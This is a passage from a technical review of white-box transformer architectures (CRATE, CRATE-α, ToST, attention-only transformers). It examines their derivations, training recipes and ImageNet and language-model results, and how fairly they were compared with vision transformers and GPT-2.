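Both designs had the same training recipe, which is fair in one sense. Yu and colleagues trained every model for 150 epochs, or passes through the data, with an optimizer called Lion. They varied the training images only by random cropping and horizontal flipping. (A general paragraph in the longer paper also lists stronger random distortions for pre-training. This conflicts with its own paragraph on ImageNet-1K, and the 2023 paper mentions those distortions only for fine-tuning.)

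This training recipe is light for a ViT. Transformers overfit easily on a dataset of ImageNet-1K's size, and established recipes for training them on it use much heavier augmentation (random changes to the training images). This is probably why ViT-Small is only 0.9 points more accurate than ViT-Tiny in the table, despite having almost four times as many parameters. If the recipe reduces the accuracy of larger models most, the gap at 22 million parameters is also smaller than it would be between well-trained models.

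The hyperparameters may also favour CRATE. Yu and colleagues found that doubling or halving the learning rate lowered CRATE-Base's accuracy by 0.5 to 0.6 points. Doubling the weight decay, which penalizes large weights, or cutting it to a tenth had a similar effect. The shared settings are therefore close to the best ones for CRATE, but Yu and colleagues reported no such tests for ViTs, which might do better with other settings.

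Longer training with the same recipe would not help CRATE much. CRATE-Base reached 69.5% after 90 epochs, 70.8% after 150 and 70.9% after 300. None of these runs used heavier augmentation, so they don't show how much CRATE would gain from it. The original comparison is good evidence of how the two designs compare under one light training recipe, but not of how they compare on ImageNet-1K when each is trained well.

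### More data and smaller patches

In a second set of experiments, Yu and colleagues reduced the shortage of data by pre-training models on ImageNet-21K for 90 epochs and then fine-tuning them on ImageNet-1K. They also reduced the patch width from 16 pixels to 8, which quadrupled the number of patches to 784.

The parameter counts in the paper's table include a classifier for all 21,841 classes. For CRATE-Base, that classifier accounts for 16.8 of the 38.83 million parameters, and fine-tuning replaces it with a much smaller one. The counts also show that two model names have changed meaning. They match a CRATE-Tiny with tokens of length 192 and a CRATE-Small with tokens of length 384, which are half and two thirds of the lengths in the first experiment. The next table gives approximate parameter counts with a 1,000-class classifier. The ViT-Small result comes from a separate comparison in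 the same paper.

| Token length | CRATE | Parameters | Accuracy | ViT | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | Tiny | 1.7 million | 62.7% | Tiny | 6.3 million | 71.8% |
| 384 | Small | 6.1 million | 74.2% | Small | 22 million | 80.9% |
| 768 | Base | 22.8 million | 79.5% | Base | 86.6 million | 85.8% |

CRATE is 6.3 to 9.1 points behind vision transformers with equal token lengths, but CRATE-Base is only 1.4 points behind ViT-Small, which has an equal number of parameters. That gap is almost the same as the 1.6 points on ImageNet-1K alone. Both models gained more than eight points from more data and finer patches, so CRATE-Base evidently benefits from these changes about as much as ViT-Small does. This makes the original comparison somewhat more credible, although more data and heavier augmentation are not interchangeable.

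At about 6 million parameters the order reverses, and CRATE-Small beats ViT-Tiny by 2.4 points. This is CRATE's best result in either paper, but it depends on a surprisingly weak baseline. ViT-Tiny gained only 0.3 points over its earlier score despite about eleven times as many pre-training images and much smaller patches. CRATE-Small also needs about 60% more computation than ViT-Tiny. Rerunning ViT-Tiny with its own hyperparameters would show whether the reversal is real.

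On the CRATE project page, Yu and colleagues report accuracy above 80% on ImageNet-1K with 25% of ViT's parameters. No original CRATE model in the two papers' tables reaches 80%. The closest, at 79.5%, is CRATE-Base with 8-pixel patches and ImageNet-21K pre-training. It has 26% of ViT-Base's parameters when both models have 1,000-class classifiers, and exactly 25% when only the layers are counted. The claim therefore probably refers to this model, with its accuracy rounded up.

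CRATE's 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet compares with 85.8% for ViT-Base in the same experiment. It is 8.7 points higher than the 70.8% result, but the layers are the same in both models. The gain comes from a larger dataset and from smaller patches, which raise the computation per image more than fivefold. CRATE-α was intended to beat this earlier best result of 79.5% in 2024.

### Replacing CRATE's blocks with standard ones

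Yu and colleagues replaced each of CRATE's blocks with its ViT counterpart to find out which block lowers CRATE's accuracy. CRATE-MLP keeps subspace attention but uses a ViT's MLP, while CRATE-MHSA keeps the sparse coding block but uses a ViT's attention. All four models use the Small configuration with 8-pixel patches. They were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K for 50 epochs. The parameter and computation figures are again estimates, based on tokens of length 384.

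| Model | Attention | Second block | Parameters in the layers | Multiplications per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | Subspace | Sparse coding | 5.3 million | 11.3 billion | 74.2% |
| CRATE-MHSA | Standard | Sparse coding | 8.8 million | 14.1 billion | 77.8% |
| CRATE-MLP | Subspace | MLP | 17.7 million | 19.6 billion | 79.2% |
| ViT | Standard | MLP | 21.2 million | 22.4 billion | 80.9% |

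Replacing CRATE's sparse coding block with an MLP raises ImageNet accuracy by 5.0 points, replacing its subspace attention with standard attention raises it by 3.6, and making both changes raises it by 6.7. Putting subspace attention into a ViT lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, and putting in the sparse coding block lowers it by 3.1.

Much of the MLP's advantage may come from its size, since it has eight times as many parameters as the square dictionary. CRATE-Base keeps both derived blocks and makes up for the missing MLP by doubling the token length, reaching 79.5% in the same setup. Its layers have 21.2 million parameters, compared with CRATE-MLP's 17.7 million, so the two are about equally accurate for their size. But CRATE-Base needs 33.7 billion multiplications per image, about 70% more than CRATE-MLP.

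The case against the shared attention matrix, which follows from the objective, is stronger. Replacing it with separate query, key and value matrices raises accuracy by 3.6 points and adds only 3.5 million parameters and about a quarter more computation. Sharing may have other benefits, since CRATE did best of the four at locating objects without training for that task.

Removing the sparse coding block altogether has a larger effect, lowering the accuracy of CRATE-Base trained on ImageNet-1K from 70.8% to 61.9%. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the block is effective, and it clearly does something useful. However, removing it also removes a third of each layer's parameters and the layer's ReLU, so we can't tell from this result whether sparse coding matters or whether any small nonlinear block would do as well.

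ImageNet-1K accuracy fell to 67.6% when ISTA's original shrinkage function, which keeps large negative entries, replaced the ReLU. This version also used a threshold of 1 instead of 0.01, so the drop could come from the much stronger shrinkage as well as from allowing negative codes.

### Transfer to other image datasets

CRATE comes closest to ViTs when fine-tuned on smaller datasets. Yu and colleagues pre-trained the models in this table on ImageNet-1K, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and collections of flower species and pet breeds.

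| Dataset | CRATE-Tiny | ViT-Tiny | CRATE-Base | ViT-Small | CRATE-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.9% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Oxford Flowers-102 | 84.6% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 81.4% | 88.5% | 85.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% |

CRATE-Base is within 0.5 points of ViT-Small on three of the four datasets, including flowers, where it is slightly ahead. On pets, it is 3.3 points behind, and CRATE-Tiny is 7.1 points behind ViT-Tiny. After pre-training on ImageNet-21K, CRATE-Small and ViT-Tiny, which each have about 6 million parameters, differ by at most 0.3 points on all four datasets. In that setup, ViT-Base is 0.8 to 2.8 points ahead of CRATE-Base but has almost four times as many parameters.

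### Training without class labels, and language

The accuracy gap is wider when the models learn image features without labels. DINO is a training method in which one network learns to match another network's output on a different crop of the same image. Yu and colleagues trained CRATE-Base with DINO for 100 epochs, citing limited computing resources, then fitted a linear classifier to the features. With 8-pixel patches, CRATE-Base reached 67.42% on ImageNet-1K, compared with 75.63% for ViT-Small, which has about as many parameters.

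CRATE also did worse than standard transformers at filling in missing image patches and on two language tasks. In masked autoencoding, a network reconstructs an image from 25% of its patches. CRATE's reconstruction error on new images was 0.303, compared with 0.267 for a standard model with more than three times as many parameters. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, CRATE scored 80.3%, compared with 83.0% for a standard masked autoencoder of about the same size. When trained to fill in missing words, like BERT, a 61-million-parameter CRATE averaged 74.4 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while a 41-million-parameter BERT averaged 77.5. When trained to predict the next word, like GPT-2, CRATE had a loss of 3.37 on web text, compared with 3.04 for a GPT-2 of similar size. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, so CRATE's typical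 probability for that token was about 28% lower.

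## CRATE-α: what was changed to scale up, and what it gained

The original CRATE's accuracy on ImageNet-1K rose only 0.5 points from Base to Large, although the number of parameters more than tripled. In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), including three of CRATE's designers, traced this to the sparse coding block. They built a larger block, left subspace attention unchanged, and called the result CRATE-α.

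The CRATE-α paper attributes CRATE's difficulty in scaling mainly to the size of its square dictionary, which has only an eighth as many parameters as a ViT's MLP. It adds that a single optimization step with an orthogonal dictionary may do little to make tokens sparse.

The evidence that CRATE scales badly is weaker than the diagnosis suggests, because the 0.5-point gain comes from models trained on ImageNet-1K alone, where ordinary ViTs scale no better. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, with 16-pixel patches, ViT-Large scored 1.4 points below ViT-Base after training on ImageNet-1K but 1.2 points above it after pre-training on ImageNet-21K. *MAPS* (2026), a study that probes 20 public image models, lists a ViT-Large at 79.66% and a ViT-Base at 81.07%, both trained only on ImageNet-1K. Yang and colleagues report no results for an original CRATE-Large pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, so it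 is unclear how much the original design would have improved with size, given enough data.

### The new sparse coding block

CRATE-α's dictionary $D$ has $4d$ columns, so the code $A$ has $4d$ entries per token. The block still approximately solves CRATE's LASSO problem, but the unknown is now $A$. Here $Z$ denotes the tokens that leave the attention block, $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, and $\eta$ is the step size.

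CRATE could use the tokens themselves as a first guess at the code. In CRATE-α the code is longer than the token, so ISTA starts from zero and takes two steps:

$$A_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\eta D^\top Z - \eta\lambda\mathbf{1}\right), \qquad A_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(A_1 + \eta D^\top(Z - DA_1) - \eta\lambda\mathbf{1}\right).$$

The first step compares each token with every column of the dictionary. The second rebuilds the token from $A_1$, computes the error, and adjusts the code to correct for it.

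Yang and colleagues added their changes one at a time to a Base model with 32-pixel patches. They pre-trained every version on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1K. The parameter counts for the first two versions are estimates from the layer dimensions.

| Version | Output of the block | Parameters | Top-1 accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CRATE | One ISTA step from the tokens | 24.5 million | 68.5% | |
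| Wide dictionary, two steps | $DA_2$ | 45.7 million | 73.8% | 5.3 |
| Separate output dictionary $\hat D$ | $\hat DA_2$ | 74.0 million | 75.8% | 2.0 |
| Skip connection (CRATE-α) | $Z + \hat DA_2$ | 74.0 million | 76.5% | 0.7 |

Two thirds of the improvement came with the wide dictionary, but that version also takes a second step, starts from a different point and has nearly twice as many parameters as the original. Any of these differences could be responsible. The skip connection is the only change that adds no parameters. It raised accuracy by 0.7 points, or 350 of the 50,000 test images, but each version was run only once.

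### Which changes the derivation still covers

The wide dictionary improves on CRATE's derivation in one respect, by allowing many exact codes for each token where the square dictionary allowed only one.

A token of length 768 has a code with 3,072 entries, so if each layer passed its code to the next, tokens would become four times longer at every layer. Buchanan and colleagues list three properties that a network can't have all at once: tokens of constant length, a wide dictionary, and layers whose output is a sparse code. CRATE gives up the wide dictionary, while CRATE-α gives up the sparse output by multiplying the code by a dictionary to get a token of the original length.

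This is a substantial departure. Like the output of a ViT's MLP, a product such as $DA_2$ almost never contains an exact zero. The block now computes a sparse code internally, but it is no longer a step towards sparse tokens. (The change does remove a conflict in the original design, since tokens can have negative entries again, as the derivation of subspace attention assumes.)

With a single dictionary, the block can still serve as a denoiser. In the plane again, let the dictionary have four columns that point in both directions along each axis, with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. For the token $(1, 0.1)$, the first step gives the rightward column a weight of 0.4 and all others zero. This code reconstructs $(0.4, 0)$, leaving a residual of $(0.6, 0.1)$. The second step raises the weight to 0.6, so the output is $(0.6, 0)$. The block has denoised the token by shortening it and removing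 its off-axis part.

The separate output dictionary breaks this connection. The optimization problem contains only $D$, and its solution is a code from which $D$ can rebuild the token. In CRATE-α, the weight of 0.6 instead multiplies a column of $\hat D$, and that column can point in any direction after training. If it pointed upwards, the output would be $(0, 0.6)$. The derivation does not require the output to resemble the input or to have the same coding rate $R$.

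CRATE's attention block already had a freely learned output matrix where the derivation called for the subspace matrices. In slides on their study of CRATE, Hu and colleagues say that this matrix came "at the expense of interpretability". The same objection applies to $\hat D$. In both blocks, replacing a matrix determined by the objective with a freely learned one improved accuracy.

The skip connection would be easy to justify with a single dictionary, because it would make the block take a partial denoising step. Adding the token to its denoised version gives twice their average. In the example, the sum is $(1, 0.1) + (0.6, 0) = (1.6, 0.1)$, which lowers the off-axis share from 0.100 to 0.063. With a separate dictionary, the skip connection instead adds a learned correction to the token, as in an ordinary transformer.

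### How close the block is to an MLP

If ISTA stopped after one step, the block's output would be

$$Z + \hat D\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\eta D^\top Z - \eta\lambda\mathbf{1}\right).$$

This is an MLP with a skip connection, and its matrices $\eta D^\top$ and $\hat D$ have the same shapes as those in a ViT. The ViT's MLP differs only in that it uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and learns a separate offset for each entry instead of subtracting the same number from all of them.

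The second ISTA step is therefore the main difference between CRATE-α's block and an MLP. As in ordinary ISTA, this step uses the coefficient on each dictionary column to reduce the coefficients on similar columns. It adds no parameters because it reuses $D$, but it doubles the block's computation.

Yang and colleagues report no version with a single step, so their results do not show whether this competition improves accuracy. The gains could come entirely from making the block larger and more like an MLP. Yu and colleagues' earlier experiment is consistent with that explanation: replacing CRATE's sparse coding block with a standard MLP raised a Small model's accuracy by 5.0 points.

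Yang and colleagues nevertheless maintain that their design "still preserves the mathematical interpretability of the model". They argue that the block first identifies sparse patterns in a token by encoding it over a learned dictionary, then uses the code to refine the token. They also point out that CRATE-α is better at outlining objects without training for that task. This result is evidence about the model's learned features, not about its derivation.

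The dictionary argument reasonably describes the block's form. Each entry of the code measures how much of one column of $D$ is present, and the block adds the matching column of $\hat D$ in response. But we can describe each hidden unit of an ordinary MLP in the same way, by the pattern that activates it and the vector it adds. If this description makes CRATE-α white-box, it largely makes the ViT's MLP white-box too.

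The claim also has little support beyond this description. In the conference version's checklist, Yang and colleagues state that the paper "does not include theoretical results". They did not repeat the layer-by-layer measurements of compression and sparsity that Yu and colleagues made for CRATE, and those earlier measurements don't carry over to a network whose tokens are no longer sparse. In the main text of their textbook, Buchanan and colleagues present the version with one dictionary and no skip connection. They explain in a footnote that the tested models had a second dictionary and a skip connection, which brought "very slight empirical gains". In the experiment with 32-pixel patches, these two changes contributed 2.7 of the 8.0 points gained.

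### Results on ImageNet

The full set of models covers two sizes and several patch widths. A name such as B/16 means a Base model with patches 16 pixels wide. All six models in the table were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and used images 224 pixels wide. The computation figures for the models with 8-pixel patches are estimates.

| Model | Multiplications per image | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-α-B/32 | 6.4 billion | 76.5% |
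| CRATE-α-B/16 | 25.8 billion | 81.2% |
| CRATE-α-B/8 | 111 billion | 83.2% |
| CRATE-α-L/32 | 22.8 billion | 80.2% |
| CRATE-α-L/14 | 119.7 billion | 83.9% |
| CRATE-α-L/8 | 386 billion | 85.1% |

CRATE-α-B/8 is 12.4 points more accurate than the original CRATE-Base trained on ImageNet-1K. The old design had already gained 8.7 of these points from more data and smaller patches. The other 3.7 come from the new block and a new training recipe together.

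With 32-pixel patches, where Yang and colleagues used the same training recipe for both designs, the new block gained 8.0 points. It may help less when patches are smaller and attention operates on more tokens. The original CRATE may also do badly under the new recipe. Training the old B/8 model with that recipe would test this.

Going from Base to Large adds 3.7 points with 32-pixel patches and 1.9 with 8-pixel patches. Both 8-pixel models were trained on the same data, so the 1.9 points come from model size, although Yang and colleagues credit them partly to a larger training dataset. They report no CRATE-α trained on ImageNet-1K alone, so the effect of the additional data on this architecture is unknown.

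A model can get most of the benefit of small patches without using them in pre-training. Yang and colleagues pre-trained a Large model with 32-pixel patches and switched to 14-pixel patches for fine-tuning. It reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the model that used 14-pixel patches throughout, and took 36% as much computing time. Switching from 32 to 8 pixels gave 84.2% in 16% of the computing time of the full 8-pixel run, which reached 85.1%.

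CRATE-α also did better than CRATE on other image tasks. With 32-pixel patches, the Base model's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 89.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4% to 88.2% on pet breeds. On ADE20K, where a model labels every pixel of a scene, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 30.3% to 35.4%.

### Fair and unfair comparisons with ViTs

Yang and colleagues motivate their work with the 13.2-point gap in accuracy between CRATE-B/16, at 70.8%, and ViT-B/16, at 84.0%. The two models differ in training data, image resolution and size, all of which affect accuracy. CRATE was trained only on ImageNet-1K, with images 224 pixels wide. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained the ViT, which has almost four times as many parameters, on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned it on images 384 pixels wide. When they trained the same ViT on ImageNet-1K alone, still with the higher resolution,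 it scored 77.9%, which cuts the gap to 7.1 points.

The 77.9% is itself a poor guide to what a ViT can do with that dataset. DeiT, a family of ViTs from 2020, has essentially the standard architecture but a much heavier training recipe. *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (2026) uses DeiT's augmentation and lists its ingredients, which include blending pairs of images, pasting parts of one image into another and erasing random regions. *Vision-TTT* (2026) gives DeiT's accuracies and the computation of several ViTs, which make a more informative comparison possible:

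| Model | Pre-training data | Image width | Parameters | Multiplications per image | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 224 | 23 million | 6.4 billion | 70.8% |
| DeiT-Small | ImageNet-1K | 224 | 22 million | 4.6 billion | 79.8% |
| DeiT-Base | ImageNet-1K | 224 | 86 million | 17.6 billion | 81.8% |
| CRATE-α-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 72 million | 25.8 billion | 81.2% |
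| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 384 | 86 million | 55.4 billion | 84.0% |
| CRATE-α-L/14 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 254 million | 119.7 billion | 83.9% |
| CRATE-α-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 336 | 254 million | 210 billion | 84.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 384 | 307 million | 191 billion | 85.2% |

The original CRATE-B/16 is 9.0 points behind DeiT-Small and 1.6 points behind the ViT-Small trained with the same light recipe as CRATE. Heavier augmentation might help CRATE too, but the ViT in the original comparison clearly performed far below what the architecture can achieve.

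CRATE-α comes closest to a ViT with the L/16 models, where it is 0.6 points behind. Yang and colleagues chose the resolution of 336 pixels so that the two models would need similar computation, and both processed about 35.5 images per second. At equal resolution, CRATE-α would be considerably slower. The training recipes also differ, and the ViT's dates from 2020.

Other pairs in the table are less favourable to CRATE-α. ViT-B/16 matches the accuracy of CRATE-α-L/14 with less than half the computation and about a third of the parameters. DeiT-Base is slightly more accurate than CRATE-α-B/16, although it was trained on less than a tenth as many different images.

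Yang and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the gap between CRATE-α and ViT narrows with model size, from 2.8 points for the B/16 models to 0.6 for the L/16 models, and suggest that CRATE-α can nearly match ViTs at large scale. But the Base comparison uses CRATE-α at 224 pixels and a ViT at 384, while the Large comparison raises CRATE-α to 336, so some of the narrowing must come from the higher resolution.

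Standard ViTs have also improved since. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual sequence of attention and MLP but updates components such as normalization and position encoding. Its Base model reaches 84.2% on ImageNet-1K, compared with 83.8% for DeiT-III-Base, an improved successor to DeiT. *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* reports 86.6% at 384 pixels for a large ViT variant with built-in assumptions about image layout. CRATE-α-L/8's 85.1% is respectable by these standards, but the model requires about seven times as much computation as ViT-B/16 at 384 pixels.

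### The cost of the larger block

CRATE-α loses most of the original CRATE's reduction in parameters relative to a ViT. Each layer has $10d^2$ parameters, compared with $12d^2$ in a ViT, and the difference comes entirely from the shared matrix in subspace attention.

With these changes, CRATE needs more computation than a ViT. For each token, the sparse coding block performs four multiplications by a $d \times 4d$ matrix, three for the two ISTA steps and one for the output, whereas an MLP performs two. CRATE-α-B/16 therefore takes 25.8 billion multiplications per image, 47% more than the 17.6 billion of ViT-B/16 at the same resolution. On the same graphics card, CRATE-α-B/16 processed 233 images per second and ViT-B/16 processed 375. For the L/14 models, the speeds were 56 for CRATE-α and 85 for the ViT. Yang and colleagues write that CRATE-α "matches ViT's efficiency while achieving similar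 accuracy", which is true of parameters but not of speed.

### The Huge model

To train a still larger model, Yang and colleagues used image-caption pairs from the DataComp-1B dataset. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce a vector, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. The model can then classify a photograph by finding the class name whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. This is zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on ImageNet's labels.

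CRATE-α served as the image encoder, alongside a pretrained, frozen text encoder. Training used 2.56 billion samples with images 84 pixels wide, then 512 million with images 224 pixels wide. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-1K rose from 60.8% for the Base model to 69.8% for Large and 72.3% for Huge, which has 527 million parameters.

Yang and colleagues also trained a ViT-Huge, which reached 79.1%, 6.8 points more than CRATE-α. Before the second stage of training it had scored 72.2%, almost equal to CRATE-α's final score. They do not mention this result in the abstract or introduction, and in the discussion they say only that the ViT had "improved performance".

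The ViT was trained with twice CRATE-α's batch size, more image augmentation and shorter captions, and it used an average over all tokens instead of the class token. These differences may explain part of the gap. Still, this is the only comparison at the Huge size, and it does not support the idea that CRATE-α catches up with ViTs as models grow.

### Language modelling and later work

CRATE-α also narrowed the gap in predicting text without closing it. Yang and colleagues trained two versions on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and compared their losses with existing results for CRATE and GPT-2:

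| Model | Parameters | Share of planned training completed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Base | 60 million | 100% | 3.37 |
| CRATE-α-Small | 57 million | 80% | 3.28 |
| CRATE-α-Base | 120 million | 55% | 3.14 |
| GPT-2-Base | 124 million | 100% | 2.85 |

A difference of 0.29 means CRATE-α-Base typically gives the correct next token a probability about 25% lower than GPT-2 does. Yang and colleagues stopped both runs early for lack of time and resources, and more training would probably have lowered the losses. But CRATE-α-Base also has a higher loss than a GPT-2 with only 64 million parameters, whose loss is 3.04.

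Buchanan and colleagues repeat these losses in the 2026 edition of their textbook but don't mention that training was incomplete. They acknowledge the remaining gap to GPT-2 and report no larger CRATE-α. More recent work in the same line has used smaller models. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) proposes a network with about 31% fewer parameters than CRATE and reports 88.88% on CIFAR-10, against CRATE's 89.18%.

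## Other attention layers derived from coding rates

CRATE-α enlarges the sparse coding block and leaves subspace attention unchanged. Other researchers have changed the attention layer, either by rewriting the coding-rate objective or by optimizing it with a different algorithm. Buchanan and colleagues claim in their textbook that this approach leads to designs that can be "significantly simpler and more efficient". The main evidence is the Token Statistics Transformer for efficiency and the attention-only transformer for simplicity.

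### Attention without pairwise comparisons

Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons. CRATE scales the same way because its softmax acts on the full matrix of dot products. In *Token Statistics Transformer*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) derive an attention layer that needs no dot products between tokens, and they call the resulting network ToST.

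They start from the class-by-class compression term of the original rate reduction, with soft groups in place of classes. Let $\Pi_{jk}$ be the weight with which token $j$ belongs to group $k$, and let $N_k$ be the group's total weight. Each token's weights sum to 1. The objective is

$$R^c(Z, \Pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\log\det(I + cM_k), \qquad M_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Pi_{jk}\,z_jz_j^\top, \qquad c = \frac{d}{\epsilon^2}.$$

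Unlike in CRATE's version, a token that hardly belongs to a group adds little to that group's cost.

The gradient of a log-determinant contains a matrix inverse. CRATE replaces the inverse with a truncated series, but Wu and colleagues replace the log-determinant itself with an upper bound. For any orthogonal matrix $Q$,

$$\log\det(I + cM) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(1 + c\lambda_i) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\!\left(1 + c\,(Q^\top MQ)_{ii}\right).$$

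The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave. Each diagonal entry of $Q^\top MQ$ is a weighted average of the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, so its logarithm is at least the same weighted average of their logarithms. Across all the diagonal entries, each eigenvalue's weights add up to 1, so summing these averages gives the left-hand side. The two sides are equal exactly when the columns of $Q$ are eigenvectors of $M$.

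For example, let $M$ be the 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are all 1, with $c = 1$. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so the log-determinant is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. In the original axes, the diagonal entries are 1 and 1, so the bound is $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$. Rotating the axes by 45° makes the diagonal entries 2 and 0, so the bound is exact.

Now give each group its own orthogonal matrix $U_k$. The $i$-th diagonal entry of $U_k^\top M_kU_k$ is the weighted mean square of the tokens' coordinates along direction $i$. Call it $m_{ki}$. A gradient step on the bound is then

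$$z_j \leftarrow z_j - \frac{\tau}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Pi_{jk}\,U_kD_kU_k^\top z_j, \qquad (D_k)_{ii} = \frac{c}{1 + c\,m_{ki}},$$

where $D_k$ is diagonal and $\tau$ sets the step size. Each head projects a token, multiplies each coordinate by a single number and projects back. Directions in which the group has little spread have a large entry in $D_k$, so the step shrinks them most. Tokens influence one another only through the mean squares, which take one pass over the tokens to compute. For a head with $p$ directions, the time grows as $pN$, compared with $pN^2$ for ordinary attention.

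This step works much better than subspace attention on the four tokens from the CRATE example. One group contains $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, and the other contains $(0.1, 1)$ and $(-0.1, -1)$. We set $\epsilon^2 = 0.1$, so that $c = 20$, and $\tau/N = 0.05$. In the first group, the mean squares are 1 along the horizontal axis and 0.01 along the vertical one. The step multiplies the horizontal coordinates by 0.95 and the vertical ones by 0.17, turning $(1, 0.1)$ into $(0.95, 0.017)$. By symmetry, the off-axis share falls from 0.100 to 0.018 for all four tokens. CRATE's attention moved two of them away from their axis, partly because it averages coordinates whose signs matter, whereas ToST uses only squares.

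The objection that CRATE's attention raises $R^c$ doesn't apply to this step either, because the derivation neither truncates a series nor inserts a softmax into the gradient. With fixed groups and a small enough step size, the bound must fall. The remaining weakness is that $R^c$ itself may not fall, because the bound is exact only if $U_k$ fits the tokens of the particular image, and a trained network uses the same $U_k$ for every image.

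### From the bound to a working network

Wu and colleagues make several changes before training, including replacing the square matrices $U_k$ with narrow ones that have $p$ columns, as in CRATE. The bound still holds if every group already lies within its subspace, but the step loses much of its effect if the group lies only near it. In the example, narrow matrices reduce each head to one axis. The head for the horizontal axis then shortens the horizontal part of $(1, 0.1)$ and leaves the vertical part unchanged, so the off-axis share rises slightly, to 0.105. Each head in ToST-Small has 48 directions, so it can still suppress the weak ones among them, but it can't change anything outside its subspace.

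The network computes the group weights $\Pi_{jk}$ with a softmax over the squared lengths of a token's projections. This softmax over subspaces appears in CRATE's derivation of single-token denoising but not in CRATE's attention block. Wu and colleagues rescale the projections before computing these weights, drop the requirement that the $U_k$ be orthogonal, and use a free output matrix, as CRATE does.

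The rest of the network is largely standard, with layer normalization, skip connections and an ordinary MLP. Most other design choices come from XCiT, a 2021 vision transformer that computes attention between the entries of tokens rather than between tokens. Wu and colleagues removed XCiT's module for mixing neighbouring patches because it doesn't fit the derivation. The last two layers use conventional attention to collect information from the patches into the class token.

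ToST-Small reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with both additions, the rescaled group weights and an MLP. Replacing the MLP with CRATE's sparse coding block lowered accuracy to 87.4%, removing the rescaling lowered it to 85.2%, and doing both lowered it to 80.6%. The rescaling, which doesn't come from the objective, contributed more than the choice of second block.

Wu and colleagues also measured the bound at each layer of ToST-Small, using 500 training and 500 validation images from ImageNet, and found that it mostly decreases with depth. As with the similar curves for CRATE, the decrease can't be attributed to attention alone.

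### ToST's accuracy, memory and speed

Wu and colleagues trained ToST and XCiT on ImageNet-1K for 400 epochs with XCiT's augmentation recipe. For ViTs, they used the published DeiT models. The last column gives accuracy after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToST-Tiny | 5.8 million | 67.3% | 78.3% |
| ToST-Small | 22.6 million | 77.9% | 82.7% |
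| ToST-Medium | 68.1 million | 80.3% | 84.5% |
| XCiT-Small | 24.9 million | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| XCiT-Medium | 80.2 million | 81.5% | 87.6% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 79.8% | 88.8% |
| ViT-Base | 86.6 million | 81.8% | 89.3% |

ToST-Small is 1.9 points behind ViT-Small on ImageNet, and ToST-Medium is 1.5 points behind ViT-Base with 21% fewer parameters. These are small gaps against a well-trained baseline, which the original CRATE paper lacked. The gaps on CIFAR-100 are larger, at 6.1 and 4.8 points. ToST-Small also beats CRATE-Base, which has about as many parameters and scores 70.8% on ImageNet, by 7.1 points. But ToST-Small had a longer and heavier training recipe and an MLP, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two kinds of attention.

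The savings appear when there are many tokens. On one graphics card, Wu and colleagues timed 12 attention layers with tokens of length 384. At 10,000 tokens, ToST's layers were about 10 times faster than a ViT's and used almost 100 times less memory. These figures exclude the MLP, which uses the same resources in both networks. At the 197 tokens of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, comparisons between tokens account for only about 8% of ViT-Small's multiplications, so removing them can't make it much faster.

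For text, ToST replaces the averages over all tokens with running averages over the tokens so far. At a length of 8,000 tokens, the Base model used 46% of GPT-2's time and 24% of its memory, but its loss on OpenWebText was higher, at 3.20 compared with 2.84. ToST needed 304 million parameters, about two and a half times as many as GPT-2, to reach 2.88, and a 655-million-parameter version reached 2.72. Wu and colleagues used GPT-2's hyperparameters throughout, so tuning might narrow the gap. On Long-Range Arena, a set of tasks with long inputs, ToST averaged 59.9%, a standard transformer 59.2%, and S4, a state-space model, 84.0%.

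### Removing the second block

ToST changes the attention and keeps the MLP. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps CRATE's subspace attention and removes the second block. Each layer consists of attention and a skip connection, with optional layer normalization.

They also change the goal from lowering a coding rate to removing noise. In their model, a token from group $k$ is

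$$z_i = U_ka_i + \sum_{j \ne k}U_je_{i,j}, \qquad a_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \quad e_{i,j} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \delta^2I).$$

The first term is the signal, which lies in the token's own subspace, and the rest is noise in the other subspaces. The layer is

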